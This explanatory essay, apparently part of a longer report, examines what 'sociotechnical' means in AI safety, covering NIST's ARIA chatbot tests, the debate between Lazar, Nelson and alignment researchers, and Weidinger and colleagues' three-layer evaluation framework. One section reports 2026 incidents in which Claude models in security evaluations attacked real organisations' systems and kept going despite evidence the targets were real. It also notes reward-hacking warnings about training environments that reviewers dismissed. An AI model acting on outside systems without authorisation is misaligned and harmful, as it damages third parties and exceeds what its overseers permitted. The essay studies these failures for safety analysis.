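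By 2024 the argument had moved to who should do the work. Data & Society, a New York research institute, summarised two of its explainers for policymakers in *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024). In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, Brian Chen and Jacob Metcalf argue that a technology's safety in the real world always depends on bureaucracy, labour, social conventions and power as well as on its design, and that regulators need equally broad tools. In *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, Serena Oduro and Tamara Kneese ask governments to bring in people trained in the humanities and social sciences, including through hiring and procurement.

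The first recommendation is harder to act on than the second, because a regulator who accepts it still has to choose which of these forces to investigate. It would be easy to check whether an agency had followed the second, though employing a sociologist does not guarantee that the agency will consider their advice. According to Data & Society, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advised the president, recommended that the government support empirical research on AI safety, including controlled settings for testing with people.

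### Testing chatbots with people

NIST had just launched a similar programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), in May 2024, which it described as "sociotechnical testing and evaluation". NIST wanted to measure what happens when people use AI regularly in realistic settings, and so put the framework's measure function into practice.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the pilot, to which five organisations submitted seven applications, all chatbots. The tasks were discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals around a user's diet, and planning a trip. NIST gave the chatbots a fixed set of prompts, had some people try to make them break their rules, and had others use them normally. Annotators then assessed the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires.

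NIST (2025) combined the answers into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means a greater risk that the application is not valid and reliable. It published these examples:

| Application | Fixed prompts | People trying to break it | Ordinary use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

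NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, because each did a different task. But for each application, the kind of test made a large difference. The travel planner looked much safer when tested with fixed prompts than with people, while the meal planner looked much worse. This supports the idea that testing a model by itself is not enough. However, the fixed prompts for the meal planner included a request for hamburgers "the more raw, the better", along with a nut allergy and coeliac disease. Its poor result on those prompts may reflect harder questions rather than the absence of people.

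People who tried the travel planner in ordinary use gave it a risk score of 1.67, while the annotators gave it 3.06. The gap is hard to interpret because the two groups answered different questions, but a traveller may not notice that a landmark does not exist. In one set of 741 judgements about whether a chatbot had broken its rules, the annotators could not decide 111 times.

ARIA's "field testing" also relied on imagined situations. NIST told testers to suppose that they wanted to plan a meal or a trip, and to chat until they had the information they needed. It then asked how likely they were to cook the meal, and the test ended there. No employer, court or hospital took part. The tasks stood in for more serious ones, with plot spoilers representing private or dangerous information. Someone would still have to show that a chatbot that can keep the end of a series secret can also protect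 a patient's records. The pilot tested how people interact with chatbots, which is worth knowing, but it did not test the "societal risks and impacts" that NIST had announced it would.

NIST had planned to add more risks and continue the evaluations in spring 2025, according to AFCEA, a defence and technology association. The pilot report followed in November 2025. The *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, published in September 2026, sets out the components of such an evaluation, so ARIA continues at least as a method. NIST's Mark Przybocki told GovCIO Media & Research that later versions would let agencies and industries adjust the scores to their own risk tolerance. ARIA does not certify products, so a poor score has no automatic consequence.

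### The wording after 2025

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. In August 2026 NIST still had the 2023 text, including the word "socio-technical", on its website, under a notice that a revised version was in progress.

"Sociotechnical" is not on the list of things to remove, and neither MAP 1.6 nor the subcategories on appeals and on consulting affected communities mention any of the listed subjects. The instruction applies more directly to GOVERN 3, which is about workforce diversity, and to MAP 1.2, which recommends that the people who study a system's context have varied expertise and "reflect demographic diversity". NIST could delete those three words and keep the varied expertise, or it could drop the whole item. Dropping the item would do more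 damage to sociotechnical analysis, even if MAP 1.6 stayed unchanged, because a team of engineers would have less reason to include anyone who knew how a loan officer works.

NIST documents have since adopted "super intelligence", or "SI", as the term for AI, as in the November 2026 draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. "Uplift" usually means how much better people perform a task with AI than without it, so measuring it involves people as well as a model. Another November publication, on managing AI incidents, covers how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility for them. NIST's announcement does not use the word "socio-technical", but the question is familiar from Leveson's work.

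## What do AI safety researchers mean by the word, and does it change what they do?

In July 2023 Alondra Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar brought the argument to AI safety researchers in a *Science* article, *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). Nelson had led the White House science office while it prepared the Blueprint. The UK had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models, and the big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from their existing products. Lazar and Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda could not answer critical questions, and that "only a sociotechnical approach" could limit the present or future dangers of advanced AI.

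Much of that agenda concerns alignment, which means getting a model to do what its developers or users intend. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger gave two reasons why alignment may not be enough. Safety is expensive, especially if a person has to keep checking what a fast system does. It is also a common good, so the company that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. Suppose two companies sell AI agents that make payments, and one has an employee approve each payment. That company's service will be slower and more expensive, so it may lose customers to the other, even if both know how to make the service safe.

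*Safety isn't safety without a social model* (Critch, 2024) addresses researchers who want a field that is sure to help humanity, so that they don't have to worry about how others apply their work. Critch replies that "no such field exists", and that technical alignment is no exception. For example, a method that makes models more obedient also makes them more obedient to users who want to do harm.

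Many alignment researchers accept all this and still object to the emphasis. They argue that a highly capable model indifferent to human welfare would be dangerous even in a well-run institution, because it might evade human supervision, so good institutions cannot replace alignment. Technical work is also worth doing when institutions are flawed, just as it is worth inventing better precautions for research on dangerous viruses even though some laboratories use weak ones. Some researchers go further and expect systems much smarter than people to change our institutions so thoroughly that the institutions' present faults will matter little.

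How far this counts against Lazar and Nelson depends on what they mean by "only". If a sociotechnical approach includes alignment research, the two sides disagree mainly about where to put money and people, and their answers depend on which failure they expect. Someone who thinks developers can already make models obedient enough will worry most about reckless or malicious owners, while someone who expects future models to be much harder to align will want to solve alignment first, or at least at the same time.

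A more practical complaint is that a word this broad does not tell an experimenter what to vary or measure. Widening the field of AI safety does not fix this. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should include work on bias, misinformation and privacy, and that people should judge every effort to prevent harm on its merits. That seems reasonable, but a researcher could test a model for bias with a fixed list of prompts and without studying any users. The complaint has a good answer only if the sociotechnical approach comes with a method.

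### Who left the connection open?

One candidate is system safety, the branch of engineering behind Leveson's accident model. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applies Leveson's lessons to AI. Dobbe treats safety as something that emerges from technical parts, people and institutions together, so developers have to design controls for all three. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, quotes a stronger version of the claim: "A 'safe frontier model' is an oxymoron." Frontier models are the most advanced general-purpose AI models.

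Rismani, Dobbe and Moon adapted Leveson's hazard analysis for AI in *From Silos to Systems* (2024). They argue that existing methods examine the training data or the model in isolation, and so miss hazards that arise from how components interact or how a company develops its systems. According to a forum post about losing control of AI, named after Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute used one of Leveson's examples as a starting point for some of their risk modelling.

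A series of security tests in 2026 shows what such an analysis could add. Anthropic's Claude models were asked to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Their prompts said they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests, the models did have access, and they broke into the systems of real organisations.

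Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model during a test. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and judged that the models' conduct was misaligned after all, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

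Anthropic's researchers restarted the models from points partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models correctly said that the environment was simulated. But the models behaved differently in the same situation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety never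 depends on the model.

Anthropic's findings contain enough detail to sketch a control structure of Leveson's kind, though Anthropic did not present them that way. The safety constraint would be that a model under test never acts on outside systems without permission. The model, the monitoring software, Anthropic and the company that built the tests all had some control over whether that constraint held. Both companies believed the environment was sealed. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs live, would have helped reveal the mistake sooner.

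The wording of the prompt was also a control. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, instead of instructing Claude not to use the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to phrase such limits as instructions, which still apply if someone has connected the machine by mistake. Someone doing a control-structure analysis would also ask which company had to confirm that the connection was closed, and whether delaying the tests to check would have hurt anyone's interests.

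According to the same August report, Anthropic's staff dismissed as false alarms some automated warnings about the environments in which the company trains its models. The warnings flagged problems such as a model being able to earn rewards by cheating. As a result, flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects that imperfect quality control contributed to the incidents, and it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. That may help, but by the spring the company had been producing environments faster than it could vet them, and it froze changes for about a month to rebuild the process. Stricter criteria will do little if reviewers again have more warnings than they can examine.

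In Anthropic's four incidents, both the mistaken internet connection and the model's conduct needed fixing. Anthropic believes that isolating the environments as intended would have prevented the incidents, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes them as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. That description is too simple, given how differently the models behaved. In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access, so a mistaken connection cannot be the whole explanation.

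### Three layers of testing

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, also draws on system safety. It proposes a three-layer framework for evaluating AI that generates text, images, audio or video. Capability evaluation tests the AI system or its parts alone. Human-interaction evaluation studies people using the system, and systemic-impact evaluation studies its effects on society, the economy or the environment. Researchers can work on all three layers at the same time.

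Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as an example. In May 2023 an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly fell.

At the capability layer, a tester can check a model's statements against Wikipedia or ask whether a reliable source supports them. But false output does not always mislead people. A video of a cat scuba diving is probably harmless, while a convincing fake video of police brutality just before an election could do real damage. Testers can also score the realism of images automatically, but critics have found that some of these scores correlate poorly with how realistic people find the images.

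To find out whether people are deceived, researchers have to test people, for example by asking them to tell real images from synthetic ones or by measuring whether false content changes their beliefs. Such experiments can also show whether a remedy works. Weidinger and colleagues cite evidence that labelling some content as false makes people more inclined to believe content without a label. A company that correctly labels some false items could therefore leave its users more confident in the ones it missed.

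At the systemic layer, researchers might track public trust in the news or measure how much false synthetic content circulates. Weidinger and colleagues cite a study that compared activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, across places with different levels of access to a generative AI system. For the Pentagon image, a capability test could show that a model can produce a realistic image of an explosion, and an experiment could show that readers believe it. Neither would show that news outlets would repeat the story, which is how the fake picture moved the stock market.

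How persuasive false content is also depends on how it is presented and how often people see it. In studies that Weidinger and colleagues cite, people believed synthetic misinformation more readily as video than as text, and emotional appeals made it more persuasive. Repeated exposure also increased belief, so a test that shows people a false claim once may underestimate the effect of seeing it every day. A single persuasiveness score for a model would not show these differences.

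Few tests in 2023 studied people. Weidinger and colleagues collected every relevant evaluation that they knew of up to 10 October that year and sorted them by layer. They found that 85.6 per cent tested capability, 9.1 per cent human interaction and 5.3 per cent systemic impact (Google DeepMind, 2023). The collection included only tests that someone had already applied to generative AI and reported publicly. Companies seldom publish their user research, so the true share of human-interaction tests may have been higher. The percentages also give a quick automated benchmark the same weight as a long field study.

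Even the capability tests were narrow. Of the collection's 83 evaluations of how systems represent social groups or produce toxic content, about a sixth covered bias about gender and occupation, and the tests of discrimination often covered only binary gender or skin colour. Weidinger and colleagues found four evaluations of audio and none of video.

The gap remained in 2026. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that the safety studies that do involve people typically ask them to rate a model's answers. An expert can judge whether a set of instructions looks dangerous, but this does not show whether a novice could follow them. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) adds that models with similar capability scores can behave differently and so affect people differently. If that is right, a developer cannot infer these effects from the tests it already runs.

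Weidinger and colleagues also recommend that organisations be able to delay or stop a release, or suspend a system already in use, when tests reveal a problem. This is much more definite than NIST's advice to take "socio-technical implications" into account, though Weidinger and colleagues don't specify which results should stop a release. They think expert groups or democratic processes should set such thresholds.

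At the systemic layer, forecasts and pilot studies can give early warning, but researchers can measure a system's actual effects on society only after many people have used it for a while. By then the choice is whether to withdraw the system, which is harder than not releasing it. Weidinger and colleagues consider governments and civil society groups the best placed to study these effects. A government may be able to order a withdrawal, but civil society groups have to persuade someone else to act.

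### Has practice changed?

In November 2023, four months after the article in *Science*, Lazar helped to organise a two-day meeting at Stanford. It brought AI safety researchers together with people who study fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, reported that Rishi Bommasani of Stanford suggested outsiders need to see more of how companies develop models before they can tell where the public should have a say. Lazar concluded that setting goals such as "safety" takes deep technical work and an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

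Curtis and colleagues, who include alignment researchers, make a similar case in their *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*. They acknowledge that research communities have clashed over differing priorities, but find that the communities largely want the same outcomes from AI. They propose extending AI safety research to the complex interactions between people and AI, where both risks and benefits arise. The word evidently appeals to some alignment researchers, who can use it without giving up their work on alignment.

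To judge whether researchers work differently, it helps to ask whether they study people and institutions as part of the system, whether they gather evidence about them, and whether the findings could lead to a decision not to deploy. Interest in sociotechnical approaches does not show this on its own.

| Work | Studies people and institutions? | Gathers evidence about them? | Could lead to not deploying? |
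|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues' framework | Yes, users and wider society | Proposes methods, and found few existing studies | Yes, it recommends the power to stop or suspend |
| Persuasion experiments | Only the people who see the content | Yes, on their beliefs and attitudes | Only if a developer chose to act on the results |
| Curtis and colleagues' agenda | Yes | Proposes research | Depends on who takes up the research |
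| Anthropic's response to the 2026 incidents | Yes, its reviewers and outside testers | Some, from its own investigation | It paused tests and some training |

Google DeepMind uses the term "sociotechnical" in its work on the Gemini models. Its interdisciplinary teams try to anticipate risks before release, and the company wants them to understand how sociotechnical systems can cause harm. It also monitors incidents involving AI systems already in use. This is a sensible way to choose what to test, but a team's make-up is weak evidence of what the company does with the results.

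Anthropic's July and August reports do not contain the word "sociotechnical", yet they describe some changes that a system safety analyst would recommend. The company paused outside security tests of unreleased models. It then asked every organisation testing such models with reduced safeguards to confirm before each evaluation that the environment was sealed, and to monitor the model continuously. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. These decisions caused delays and applied to people as well as software. But they concerned how to test and train models safely, and a company could make all of them without asking whether it should release a model.

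There is also little evidence so far about the people involved. Anthropic has reported that reviewers dismissed valid warnings, but not how often they did so or what pressures they were under. It has since signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate the incidents, and will allow its employees to share confidential information with METR. Their accounts matter because a record of the model's actions cannot show why nobody checked the connection.
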